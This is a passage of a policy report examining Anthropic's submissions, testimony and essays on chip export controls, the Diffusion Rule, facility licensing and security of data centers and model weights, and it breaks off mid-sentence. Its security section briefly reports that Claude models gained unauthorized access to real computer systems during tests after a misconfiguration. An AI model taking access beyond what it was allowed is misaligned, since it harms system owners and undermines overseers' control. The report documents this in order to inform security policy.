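# Anthropic's public positions on compute oversight, export rules and data center security

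## Four things a government can control: chips, sites, information and permission

Anthropic is an American AI company that develops the Claude models. Since 2023 its representatives have told the US government how they would control the computing power behind advanced AI, in formal submissions, in testimony to Congress and, in 2026, in essays by the chief executive, Dario Amodei. A government can control four things: who gets AI chips, how operators secure the sites that house them, what officials know about the models under development, and which sites or models need permission. A person can favor one of these controls without favoring the others, and Anthropic's position is not the same on all four.

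*Compute* is computing power, measured in chips, in the arithmetic operations they perform, or in the electrical power they draw. A developer needs it at two stages. The first is a *training run*, in which the developer uses many chips for weeks or months to adjust an enormous set of numbers, the *model weights*, until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. The second is *inference*, which means running the finished model to answer users or carry out tasks. A *frontier model* is one at or near the highest level of capability at the time.

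Compute attracts regulators because it is the most physical ingredient of a frontier model. Software and ideas are easy to copy, but somebody has to buy, ship, house and power chips. The chips sit in data centers, the largest of which hold thousands of servers in warehouse-like buildings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025). *Compute at Scale* (2023), a study of the data center industry, points out that developers train and run large models almost exclusively in these facilities. A count of the hardware therefore gives a rough measure of what each developer can do. Regulators also have few developers to watch, because few organizations have the resources to build frontier models, according to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024).

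Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) cites an estimate that the compute used to train notable AI systems has doubled about every six months since 2010, a 350-millionfold increase over 13 years. In a submission to the White House a few weeks earlier, Anthropic (2025) projected that by 2027 training a single frontier model would take about five gigawatts of power, the output of several large nuclear reactors. US data centers consumed 176 terawatt-hours of electricity across all uses in 2023, and the Department of Energy projects that they will consume between 325 and 580 terawatt-hours in 2028, according to the Congressional Research Service.

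Compute is only a stand-in for danger. Regulating by what a model can do would be more direct, but developers often discover that only after training or even after release, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) concedes. Training compute is easier to measure, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. Legislators therefore often set a *compute threshold*, an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies.

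### One site under four kinds of control

Take a company that plans a data center with 50,000 H100 chips in order to train one model. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip that serves in the export debate as a unit for counting compute. Anthropic's submission values 1,700 of them at about $40 million, so 50,000 would cost about $1.2 billion. They would draw some 35 megawatts, and perhaps twice that with servers and cooling. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the numerical precision common in training. Suppose the training run achieves 40 percent of that:

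50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second

At this rate, the run passes 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that appears repeatedly in US rules, after about 58 days. The site is small compared with Anthropic's projection of five gigawatts, which would power about seventy such sites.

The table lists the controls that could apply. Permission has two rows because licensing a site works differently from approving a model.

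| Control | What it regulates | What triggers it | When it applies | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export control | Chips or model weights that go abroad | Type and number of chips, destination; for weights, training compute | Before shipment or transfer | The Commerce Department |
| Security standard | Protection of a site, its chips and its weights | A federal contract, or a law that makes the standard binding | Throughout operation | A standards body writes it; a customer or regulator enforces it |
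| Reporting, testing, inspection | What officials know about a site, a run or a model | A compute threshold or a test of capability | Before, during or after training | The developer still decides; an agency receives the facts |
| Facility license | Operation of a data center | Size of the site | Before the site starts up | A licensing agency |
| Release approval | Deployment of a model | A compute threshold, then test results | After training | An agency, on the testers' evidence |

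An *export control* forbids sending listed goods or technology abroad, or to foreign nationals, without a government license. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules for AI chips. In January 2025 it issued the "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", usually called the Diffusion Rule. The rule added a worldwide license requirement for advanced chips and for the weights of unpublished models trained on more than 10²⁶ operations, as the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule.

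The example company can buy and use its 50,000 chips in Ohio without an export license. In one of the roughly 150 "Tier 2" countries, which were neither close allies of the United States nor under an arms embargo, the Diffusion Rule would have required a license and counted the chips against a cap. Anthropic's March 2025 submission also uses the figure of 50,000 chips, but as the threshold for a different requirement. The government of a country with a high risk of chip smuggling would have to sign an agreement with Washington before hosting a data center larger than that. The requirement would not apply to sites in the United States.

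Security standards deal with theft and sabotage, wherever the site is. They would require a company to control who enters the building, protect its network against intruders and keep the model weights encrypted. In the same submission, Anthropic asked for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body, to write such standards for training and inference clusters. A NIST standard does not by itself bind private firms. One incentive Anthropic recommended was for federal agencies to buy only from suppliers that met the standard. A company with no federal customers could ignore it unless Congress made it law.

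A government can get information about AI development in several ways. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to notify the government before developing a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, to report how they secured the weights, and to share the results of tests in which people try to make the model misbehave. The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations, which the example run would reach in under six days, and requires the provider to evaluate the model. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) compares the two regimes and describes the European one as more extensive.

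The 2023 order also set a reporting threshold for sites. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving frontier models, quotes the requirement that operators report the existence, location and total computing power of data centers able to perform 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training. The example site reaches only half of that, 5 × 10¹⁹, so the building would not have required a notice, though its training run would have. The same building would have passed the threshold with 50,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips, which Anthropic's comment rates at 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. As each generation of chips gets faster, fewer are needed to reach a threshold set in operations per second.

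If the company had rented its chips, the cloud provider could have supplied the information. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposes that providers track how much compute each customer uses and check the identity of any customer approaching the threshold, much as banks check account holders, without looking at the customer's data. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes another source of information, asking every frontier company to admit *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access who check safety practices and report incidents.

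None of this information gives the government the power to block a model's release. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* analyzes a 2026 bill that would require companies to give the National Security Agency even the weights of covered models and the software needed to run them. Companies could still release a model before the agency had finished testing it.

A permission requirement lets an official stop a company from proceeding. Under a release approval, the example company could build its site and finish its training run, but would then have to submit the model to testers. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes a version modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration. Models above a compute threshold would have to undergo third-party tests, and the government could block deployment if the tests revealed unacceptable risks in any of four named areas.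 Under a facility license, a refusal would come earlier and could leave the company with $1.2 billion of chips it isn't allowed to switch on.

### Who proposes facility licenses

A *facility license* is a government permit that a data center above a set size needs to operate. Builders already need permits for construction and power lines, but those concern land, energy and the environment, and the agency that grants them has no reason to ask what the chips will compute. In both its White House submission and a separate report on AI infrastructure, Anthropic says it wants these ordinary permits granted faster.

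Several policy papers come close to proposing a facility license, though most attach the permission to something other than the building. The closest is a draft treaty with commentary, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Governments that joined could require the reporting of every cluster larger than 16 H100s, and the example site is more than 3,000 times that size. Large data centers could stay where they are and in private hands if they accepted monitoring to confirm that they do only non-AI work or AI work that the agreement permits. A site's right to run would depend on continuing oversight, which is a facility license in substance. But it would be part of an international agreement meant to stop a particular kind of AI, and the example company could use its site for a frontier training run only if the agreement allowed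 such runs.

A monitor needs some way to tell what the chips are doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes first excluding all hardware that could not support a large training run, such as personal computers, and then verifying that the rest is not being used for one. The paper favors banning dangerous AI directly, but proposes monitoring large training runs instead because nobody yet understands the dangers well enough to write such a ban.

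*Certified Safe* ties its license to chips and training. It recommends inspecting new large data centers and discusses chips with built-in modules that would let regulators see what workload is running. Such chips would allow "operation licenses tied to a Training Authorization", so the hardware would work only for an approved run. The example company could own the building and the chips and still need an authorization for its model.

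*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes a system that would license developers. Companies would notify the government before a frontier training run, describe their physical and computer security, report large data centers and share the results of safety tests. Only developers who submit to this oversight could train potentially risky frontier systems.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023), an earlier and more cautious treatment, distinguishes a license to develop a model from a license to deploy it, and notes that either could cover the activity or the company that carries it out. It argues that a deployment license alone may come too late, because someone can steal a model before its release. It also considers licensing too heavy a burden for the models of 2023, and reserves it for a time when models might pose severe risks to public safety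 and other regulation looked inadequate.

### Anthropic's main statements by date

Anthropic's submissions and testimony state the company's positions to government bodies. Amodei publishes his essays under his own name on his personal website, and they cover a wider range of subjects. The essays also announce company decisions. The June essay accompanied a legislative proposal from Anthropic on model testing, and in September Amodei committed the company to embedded evaluators. A proposal that appears only in an essay is best attributed to Amodei.

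**Company submissions and testimony**

- **March 6, 2025:** Anthropic sends the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) its recommendations for a national AI Action Plan.
- **April 29, 2025:** Anthropic comments on the Diffusion Rule, asking the Commerce Department to keep and strengthen it.
- **December 2, 2025:** Anthropic's head of national security testifies to a Senate subcommittee on competition with China (Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*).

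**Essays by Dario Amodei**

- **June 2026:** In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei calls for binding tests of frontier models and tighter chip controls.
- **September 12, 2026:** In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei sets out a three-step plan to slow the growth of AI capabilities.
- **November 30, 2026:** Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines five principles for federal legislation.

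## Export controls on chips and the comment on the Diffusion Rule

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chinese companies got around the restrictions, often by buying through firms in other countries, and the Diffusion Rule was meant to close that route by regulating sales almost everywhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security published the rule, titled *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), in the Federal Register on January 15, 2025, and gave exporters 120 days, until May 15, to comply with most of it.

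### How the rule rationed chips

The exceptions to the rule's worldwide license requirement depended largely on the destination.

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 close partners, among them Britain, Japan and Taiwan | No national cap |
| 2 | Roughly 150 countries | License required, national cap, small orders exempt |
| 3 | Countries under a US arms embargo, among them China and Russia | BIS presumes that it will refuse a license |

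BIS counted chips by "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800. The cap for a Tier 2 country was 790 million points over the years 2025 to 2027:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s

A single buyer in a Tier 2 country could also obtain chips totaling 26.9 million points a year, or 1,700 H100s, without needing a license or using any of the country's cap. Data center operators that wanted far more could apply for a standing authorization, which came with security conditions.

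The control on model weights left developers free to go on publishing weights for anyone to download.

### What Anthropic asked the Commerce Department to change

Anthropic filed its comment sixteen days before the compliance date. Most urgently, it asked the Commerce Department to keep the rule and its deadlines in force while officials considered changes, because Chinese companies use any delay to stockpile chips. Anthropic pointed to the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to stay within earlier export limits. Nvidia shipped about a million H20s to China in 2024, and Chinese firms ordered another 1.3 million, worth $16 billion, before the Trump administration restricted sales in April 2025.

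Some of the changes would have loosened the rule. A Tier 2 country with secure data centers and good controls on technology could move up a tier or obtain more chips, perhaps by signing an anti-smuggling agreement with the United States. Anthropic repeated its March request to make such an agreement compulsory for large data centers in countries at high risk of smuggling. The host government would have to align its export controls with US controls, act against smuggling and remote use by China, and stop its companies from working with the Chinese military. Anthropic also asked for more money and analysts for BIS.

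The small-order exemption worried Anthropic because of shell companies. Suppose thirty buyers in one Tier 2 country each order just under the limit:

30 × 1,700 = 51,000 chips

That is enough to fill the example data center from the previous section, and slightly more than the country's whole cap. No official would have reviewed the orders beforehand. A limit of 500 chips would force the same smugglers to set up about a hundred companies, but it would also require more universities and small cloud firms to apply for licenses. Anthropic proposed no number and left the choice to the End-User Review Committee, a body of four federal agencies.

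### Does more compute still mean better models?

Anthropic's case for export controls has four premises: that compute drives capability, that China cannot soon replace American chips, that the United States can enforce its controls, and that a lead around 2027 would be decisive.

The belief that compute drives capability comes from *scaling laws*, the finding that a model's performance improves predictably with its size, training data and training compute. Anthropic's comment quotes Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, who called the chip embargo his main constraint and estimated that Chinese labs might need up to four times as much compute to match American results. It also cites an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, which found that since late 2021 American labs have multiplied their training compute by five each year and Chinese labs by three. At those rates,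 the ratio of American to Chinese training compute grows by two thirds a year and is 4.6 times as large after three years.

Anthropic credits export controls for the slowdown in China, but Chinese growth slowed in late 2021, before the broad controls on AI chips came in October 2022. Earlier restrictions on Huawei and on chipmaking equipment may have contributed, and the later controls may have prolonged the slowdown. Epoch also describes at least one of its Chinese estimates as speculative.

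Strong Chinese models, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in 2026, are harder to reconcile with the claim that compute decides capability. If that claim is right and the compute gap keeps widening, Chinese models should be falling steadily further behind. Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper published in May 2026, puts the leading American systems "at least several months" ahead. Anthropic attributes the Chinese labs' progress to talented staff, smuggled chips, chips rented in other countries, and *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It accuses Chinese labs of collecting those outputs through thousands of fraudulent accounts.

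If this explanation is right, compute still matters as much as Anthropic claims, but chip controls alone cannot preserve the lead, because distillation transfers capability without moving chips. Anthropic partly accepts this and asks for separate measures against distillation, but notes that a lab needs a minimum amount of compute to distill effectively. It also argues that better algorithms cannot replace chips, because researchers need compute to run the experiments that produce those algorithms.

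### Can China replace American chips?

Anthropic's comment compares Nvidia and Huawei chips by the computation they deliver per watt of power:

| Chip | Year | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | Watts | Per watt | Relative to A100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 312 | 400 | 0.78 | 1 |
| Huawei Ascend 910 | 2019 | 320 | 350 | 0.91 | 1.17 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2024 | 2,500 | 1,200 | 2.08 | 2.67 |
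| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2024 | 780 | 750 | 1.04 | 1.33 |

Huawei's 2019 chip was more efficient than Nvidia's 2020 chip. In 2020, US rules cut Huawei off from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips, and five years later Huawei's best chip was half as efficient as Nvidia's. This is better evidence of the controls' effect than the growth rates are.

China's main problem, though, is a shortage of chips rather than their efficiency. On these figures, matching 50,000 GB200s would take about 160,000 Ascend 910Cs and 120 megawatts instead of 60. China can easily spare the extra 60 megawatts. Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told senators that China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States. But it lacks the additional 110,000 chips. According to Anthropic's comment, only 20 percent of Huawei's Ascend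 910B chips came out of the factory free of defects, a share that had not improved in five years.

Later estimates also point to a shortage of chips. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei will produce 4 percent of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece*, which argues for stricter controls, reports that Huawei is making 750,000 of its newer Ascend 950PR chips in a year, which it estimates is under 1 percent of American-designed production after adjusting for quality. The two estimates use different denominators, and both come from supporters of controls, but Huawei would be close to replacing Nvidia only if they were wrong by a factor of ten or more.

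A frontier Chinese model trained entirely on Huawei chips would weaken Anthropic's case for export controls, while one trained on Nvidia chips would show that Chinese developers still depend on American hardware. Anthropic cites US government and media reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on American chips that are banned from sale to China.

Critics of the Diffusion Rule worried about its effect on customers outside China. Nvidia argued in January 2025 that the rule would weaken American competitiveness without improving security, partly because it covered technology already common in gaming computers. Oracle, which sells cloud computing, warned that the caps would hand most of the world market to Chinese suppliers. John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, also expected capped countries to look for suppliers outside the United States. Huawei's low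 output is a good answer to this concern in the short run, because a company that cannot meet demand in China can hardly supply 150 other countries. That answer is weaker over several years. In one scenario in Anthropic's own 2026 paper, China exports older chips to poorer countries while meeting demand at home with American ones.

### Smuggling and remote access

Anthropic told the Commerce Department that smugglers had hidden processors in prosthetic "baby bumps" and packed graphics chips with live lobsters. Nvidia dismissed these stories as "tall tales". The baby bump case was real, but the woman was carrying about 200 Intel Alder Lake processors, which are ordinary PC parts, not frontier AI chips. The comment also cites 53,000 banned chips that went to China through a South Korean company between 2020 and 2023 for $12 million. That is about $226 per chip, compared with about $23,500 for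 an H100 at the price Anthropic uses, so this case doesn't show smuggling of frontier AI chips either.

Other cases concern AI servers. Singaporean prosecutors alleged a $390 million fraud involving servers that, according to Anthropic's comment, were meant for DeepSeek. Anthropic's 2026 paper cites federal charges against a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others, whom prosecutors accuse of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. That is about twice the value of all the chips in the example data center. Nvidia no longer disputes that smuggling happens. On December 3, 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He said Nvidia had not knowingly sold to companies that diverted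 chips (CBS News, *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

Smuggling on this scale supports the premise that China needs American chips, since few buyers would take such risks if Huawei sold an equivalent, but it weakens the premise that Washington can enforce its controls. Anthropic also cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their leading models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centers. This is legal because US export law covers the sale of a chip, not its use over the internet. More money for BIS might help against smuggling, but enforcement can't stop remote use while it remains legal.

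### How decisive is a lead?

In a January op-ed, Amodei (2025) forecast that by 2027 AI would likely be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science and engineering. Anthropic's comment on the Diffusion Rule states that the first nation to build such systems "will gain a decisive strategic advantage". If so, delaying China's progress even briefly could matter a great deal, and export controls are most useful if they take effect immediately.

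Anthropic is more cautious in its 2026 paper. It warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, and it expects a continuing contest in which adoption and exports matter as well as having the best model. Anthropic thinks a lead of 12 to 24 months is possible if Washington acts against both smuggling and distillation. In his June 2026 essay, Amodei describes a larger gap, comparing a nation three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines.

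The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticizes the assumption that whoever first builds human-level AI wins, which it sees as a source of the zero-sum contest between the United States and China. Anthropic has another reason for wanting a lead, which does not depend on a permanent victory. It argues that companies and governments in a close race will cut back on safety work for fear of falling behind. This reason became more important in September 2026, when Amodei proposed slowing the improvement of AI models without giving up the American lead. A slowdown that China does not join would shrink that lead, so the United States could slow down for longer if it were 18 months ahead than if it were six months ahead.

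### From the H20 to the H200

BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule and promised to formally rescind and replace it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Anthropic continued to argue for the rule's aims. In June, its co-founder Jack Clark urged a House committee to close loopholes and praised the committee's work against smuggling through third countries (Clark, 2025).

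In July the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 to China again. Officials had pointed out that Huawei already made chips with more raw computing power. Anthropic replied that inference is limited by *memory bandwidth*, the rate at which a chip reads data from its memory, rather than by raw power. The chip has to read the model's active weights again for each word or fragment of a word it produces. The H20 reads about 4 terabytes per second, so it can read 80 gigabytes of active weights at most 50 times a second, however fast it calculates. Anthropic said no Chinese-made chip matched that bandwidth. The newest models reason at length before they answer, which made inference more valuable than it had been when the original controls were written around training.

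In September 2025, Anthropic extended its ban on customers in China to companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by entities based there. Chhabra told senators in December that no other frontier developer had gone so far, and asked Congress and the administration to consider industry-wide restrictions.

Chhabra's testimony also emphasized chipmaking equipment more than the 2025 comment had. Smugglers can move finished chips, but a full set of factory tools is much harder to obtain or copy. He wanted allied governments to match American controls and to cut off parts and servicing as well as new machines. He praised the administration for keeping Nvidia's Blackwell chips away from China and urged it to withhold the slightly older H200 too. Six days after the testimony, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers. At Davos in January 2026,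 Amodei compared exporting advanced Nvidia chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, according to TBPN Digest's *Dario Amodei at Davos* (2026).

### Three bills in Congress

Congress has been stricter than the administration. Three bills would enact much of what Anthropic wants. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes their contents as of December 4, 2026.

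The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Congress would get 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips, and the bill also addresses remote access to chips in overseas data centers. The bill would not ban the H200, so it is weaker on that point than the position in Chhabra's testimony.

The MATCH Act deals with chipmaking equipment, chiefly from ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. Allied governments would have 150 days to align their controls before the United States imposed its own on their companies. Negotiators softened the bill so that servicing would need American permission instead of being banned outright. The cost would fall largely on allies, and ASML expects about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from China. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) supports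 the bill and considers the lost revenue manageable because demand for chips is growing quickly elsewhere.

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad. This is meant to let officials notice when chips bought by thirty shell companies end up in one place.

In his June essay, Amodei called MATCH and OVERWATCH "a good first step". His passage on chips does not mention the Chip Security Act, although that bill's purpose fits Anthropic's requests on smuggling. The Senate's version of the annual defense bill has included OVERWATCH since July, as WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reports. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed to attach all three bills to the final version, which Congress had not yet passed.

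### Beijing's response and the charge of self-interest

China's commerce ministry condemned the Diffusion Rule in January 2025 as an abuse of export controls. When the US government allowed H20 sales again that summer, Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about the chip's security and discouraged companies from buying it. This supports Anthropic's prediction that American sales would not divert China from self-reliance. It also suggests that Chinese officials thought the country could manage without the H20, which Anthropic had called critical. Chinese companies seem to disagree. Anthropic quotes an executive at a Chinese cloud company who described the potential impact of restricted American chips as "huge, really huge".

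An article from Fudan University in Shanghai examines the commercial and political interests behind Amodei's June essay. Anthropic stands to gain from export controls because they hold back Chinese competitors, and caps on other countries could leave more chips for American buyers. In its 2025 comment, Anthropic described American labs as short of chips and argued that there are not enough chips and power equipment to expand quickly both at home and abroad. But Anthropic also gave up revenue by banning Chinese-owned customers, as Chhabra stressed, though the ban made it harder for competitors to distill its models.

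Anthropic's opponents and allies also have financial interests in export rules. Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion in a recent quarter from sales of less advanced chips to China, according to Faisal, and Senator Jim Banks accused it of spending $5 million on lobbying against an earlier export bill. The Internet Governance Project's *Running a Race Looking Backwards* (2026) blames special-interest lobbying for Congress's strict position and cites a Reuters report that Micron, the largest American maker of memory chips, is a driving force behind the MATCH Act. Because all sides have money at stake, Huawei's production figures and the court records on smuggling are a better basis for judging the controls than anyone's motives.

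## Security of data centers and model weights

In its March 2025 submission to the White House, Anthropic argued that the theft of even one frontier model could significantly harm the whole system of export controls, because anyone who copies a model's weights gets the product of a training run without buying the restricted chips. The controls also make theft more attractive, since a country that can't buy the chips has more reason to steal the models trained on them.

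### What a stolen model is worth

The argument is strongest when the thief needs only a few copies of the model. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits in the memory of 13 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. A group that wanted help with a weapon or a cyberattack would need little more hardware than that, and export controls are unlikely to stop anyone from getting 13 chips. A government that wanted to run 3,000 copies at once for military research would need 39,000 chips, so the controls would still hinder it.

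China could make better use of a stolen model than most others who might steal one, because it already has many H20 chips. According to Anthropic, H20s run models well but are weaker than the H100 for initial training. A stolen model would let Chinese companies skip that training.

A stolen model would soon fall behind because American labs keep increasing their training compute, and whoever stole it would need chips to train a successor. Export controls therefore keep much of their value after a theft, unless the stolen model can itself do AI research. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. Whoever stole such a model could use it to do AI research, but would still need compute for the experiments.

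### What Anthropic asked the government to do

Most of the March 2025 recommendations on lab security were tasks for federal agencies. Only the procurement requirement would have bound any company.

| Recommendation | Purpose | Whom it would bind |
|---|---|---|
| NIST standards for training and inference clusters | Set out how to protect sites and networks | No company, unless a contract or law adopts them |
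| NIST standards for confidential computing | Keep weights and user data encrypted during use | No company, unless a contract or law adopts them |
| Procurement requirements | Reward better security with federal business | Suppliers of systems that support federal use |
| Channels to intelligence agencies | Exchange warnings about attackers | No company |
| Faster security clearances | Let company staff see classified warnings | The agencies that grant clearances |
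| Study of highly agentic models | Find out what security such models may need | The Department of Energy and the Director of National Intelligence |

Anthropic worded the procurement requirement to cover systems "supporting federal government deployments", which may leave a gap. A developer may keep the same weights on several clusters, and if the rule applied only to the cluster that serves the government, a thief could steal them from another.

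*Confidential computing* protects model weights while a chip is using them. A company can encrypt weights on a disk or in transit over a network, but a chip normally has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them, and anyone with full control of the machine can then read them from memory. Confidential computing keeps the decrypted weights in a protected area of the hardware that even the machine's administrator cannot read. Before the weights arrive, the chip produces a signed record of the software it is running. A separate server checks this record against an approved version and releases the decryption key only if they match. This protects against a dishonest administrator or a hacked operating system, but not against a hardware flaw or an attacker who can change which software counts as approved.

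Anthropic proposed modeling threat sharing on the Information Sharing and Analysis Centers, through which companies in sectors such as banking and electricity warn each other of attacks. AI companies would also report foreign attempts to misuse their models. The best intelligence on state hackers is often classified, so companies would need employees with security clearances to receive it. Anthropic also wanted the intelligence agencies to make foreign AI development a top priority and to work with their partners in the Five Eyes alliance of English-speaking countries.

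The proposed study concerned models that act on their own for long periods. Such a model may itself be a security risk, even if nobody tries to steal it. This was a prediction in March 2025, and in July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents that confirmed it. Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests, after a misconfiguration connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to "a failure of operational security". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the security of model weights among the measures that restrain the company's own models.

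By June 2026, Amodei was proposing binding regulation, writing that developers of advanced models "must have strong security standards" to protect their weights. They should also hire people to attack their systems regularly and work with the government against major threats. His essay does not define "strong", and Amodei has a reason to avoid detailed rules. He writes that when Anthropic gave itself rigid lists of safety requirements, items of little value could take up 95 percent of its compliance work while the lists missed some of the biggest risks. That is a fair objection to writing a checklist into law, but regulators could still specify the kinds of attacker a company must be able to withstand.

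### Fifty gigawatts at home

The March submission also asked the government to help companies build much faster. Anthropic proposed a national target of 50 gigawatts of additional power for AI by 2027. That would be enough for ten of the five-gigawatt training runs it expected, though operators would need part of it for inference. The target was two and a half times the average power that all American data centers drew in 2023, which was about 20 gigawatts.

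To reach that goal, Anthropic wanted agencies to set and enforce deadlines for permit reviews and approve transmission lines sooner. It also asked them to work with states on local permits, consider redirecting existing federal money to energy projects, and look for federal land where companies could put power plants and data centers side by side.

Anthropic's later documents gave later dates. Its April comment on the Diffusion Rule cited a projection of 50 additional gigawatts by 2030. In July, Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) estimated that the American AI sector would require at least 50 gigawatts by 2028. The March figure is a target and the other two are forecasts, so they don't contradict each other. But the difference matters for security, because a 2030 date would give NIST three more years than the March target to write a standard before companies start construction.

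### Why Anthropic wants the data centers in America

Anthropic presents fast construction as a security measure. If the United States runs short of electricity, developers may go where energy is cheap. Anthropic warns in its March submission that some authoritarian governments are already courting them, and cites press reports on data centers in the Middle East. A developer that trained models or stored weights in such a country would expose them to theft. The host government could also threaten to shut the site down unless the company obeyed. Anthropic repeated the warning in July 2025, when it welcomed the White House's AI Action Plan for its faster permits and its attention to security.

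Unlike a distant hacker, a host government controls the power grid and the police and can put pressure on local employees. Confidential computing would reduce the danger of theft, because officials who seized the servers would find encrypted weights, but it could not prevent a threat to cut the power. The agreements that Anthropic wanted before high-risk countries could host large sites would not have covered this threat either.

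The argument is weaker as a case against all foreign sites. A well-protected data center in an allied country may be safer than a poorly protected one in the United States, and hackers can reach both over a network. Anthropic accepted this in its April comment when it suggested letting countries with robust data center security have more chips. The comment's historical examples show how a country can become dependent on foreign suppliers, but they are not evidence that weights are easier to steal abroad. The American share of world chip production fell from 40 percent in 1990 to 12 percent, and Chinese firms came to dominate solar panels and batteries. Anthropic warned that the United States could likewise depend on foreign data centers within three to five years.

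Building data centers quickly in the United States can also weaken their security. Anthropic's submission set a date for the power capacity but none for the NIST standards, so companies could have finished many sites before the standards existed. Adding protection to a finished building usually costs more than designing it in. The government could have avoided this by reserving federal land and the fastest permits for sites that met a security standard. That would have given companies a reason to meet the standard without a new licensing law, but the submission did not link its requests on power and security.

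In March 2025, Anthropic asked NIST for standards on the physical security of data centers. In October 2026 it added goals on the subject, explaining that it matters more as Anthropic's own construction grows.

### Anthropic's own security commitments

Since 2023 Anthropic has published a Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for preventing catastrophic harm from its models. Early versions defined "AI Safety Levels" (ASLs), with stricter protection for more capable models. Anthropic first applied the third level, ASL-3, to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

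ASL-3's security measures include a rule that no employee can authorize sensitive access alone and a limit on how fast data can leave the network. The speed limit works because model weights are large. At 10 gigabits per second, an intruder could copy a one-terabyte model in about 13 minutes. At 10 megabits per second, copying it would take more than nine days, and the security team would have time to notice. Anthropic's earlier plans for ASL-3 also described fake model weights as bait for intruders and sweeps of its premises for listening devices.

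The ASL-3 measures protect model weights against non-state attackers, according to Anthropic's report on the standard. In its submission to the White House two months earlier, Anthropic had warned about thieves working for countries under export controls. It therefore did not promise that the standard would stop the kind of thief on which its argument in the submission depended.

Anthropic also narrowed its ASL-3 security standard shortly before applying it. Until May 14, 2025, the standard excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees whom a foreign government had recruited or coerced. The new version excluded all state-compromised insiders and sophisticated insiders acting on their own. Anthropic reasoned that ASL-3 was meant mainly to keep large numbers of people from getting help with weapons, that these people were more likely to get it by tricking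 the model than through a theft, and that few employees would be able to steal the weights. This reasoning fits the danger of amateur weapon makers but not the danger to export controls, which one capable employee and one foreign buyer would be enough to undermine.

A larger change came in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had still promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safety and security measures that kept the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research group on AI governance, recounts that the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place. The rewritten policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026),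 sets out both:

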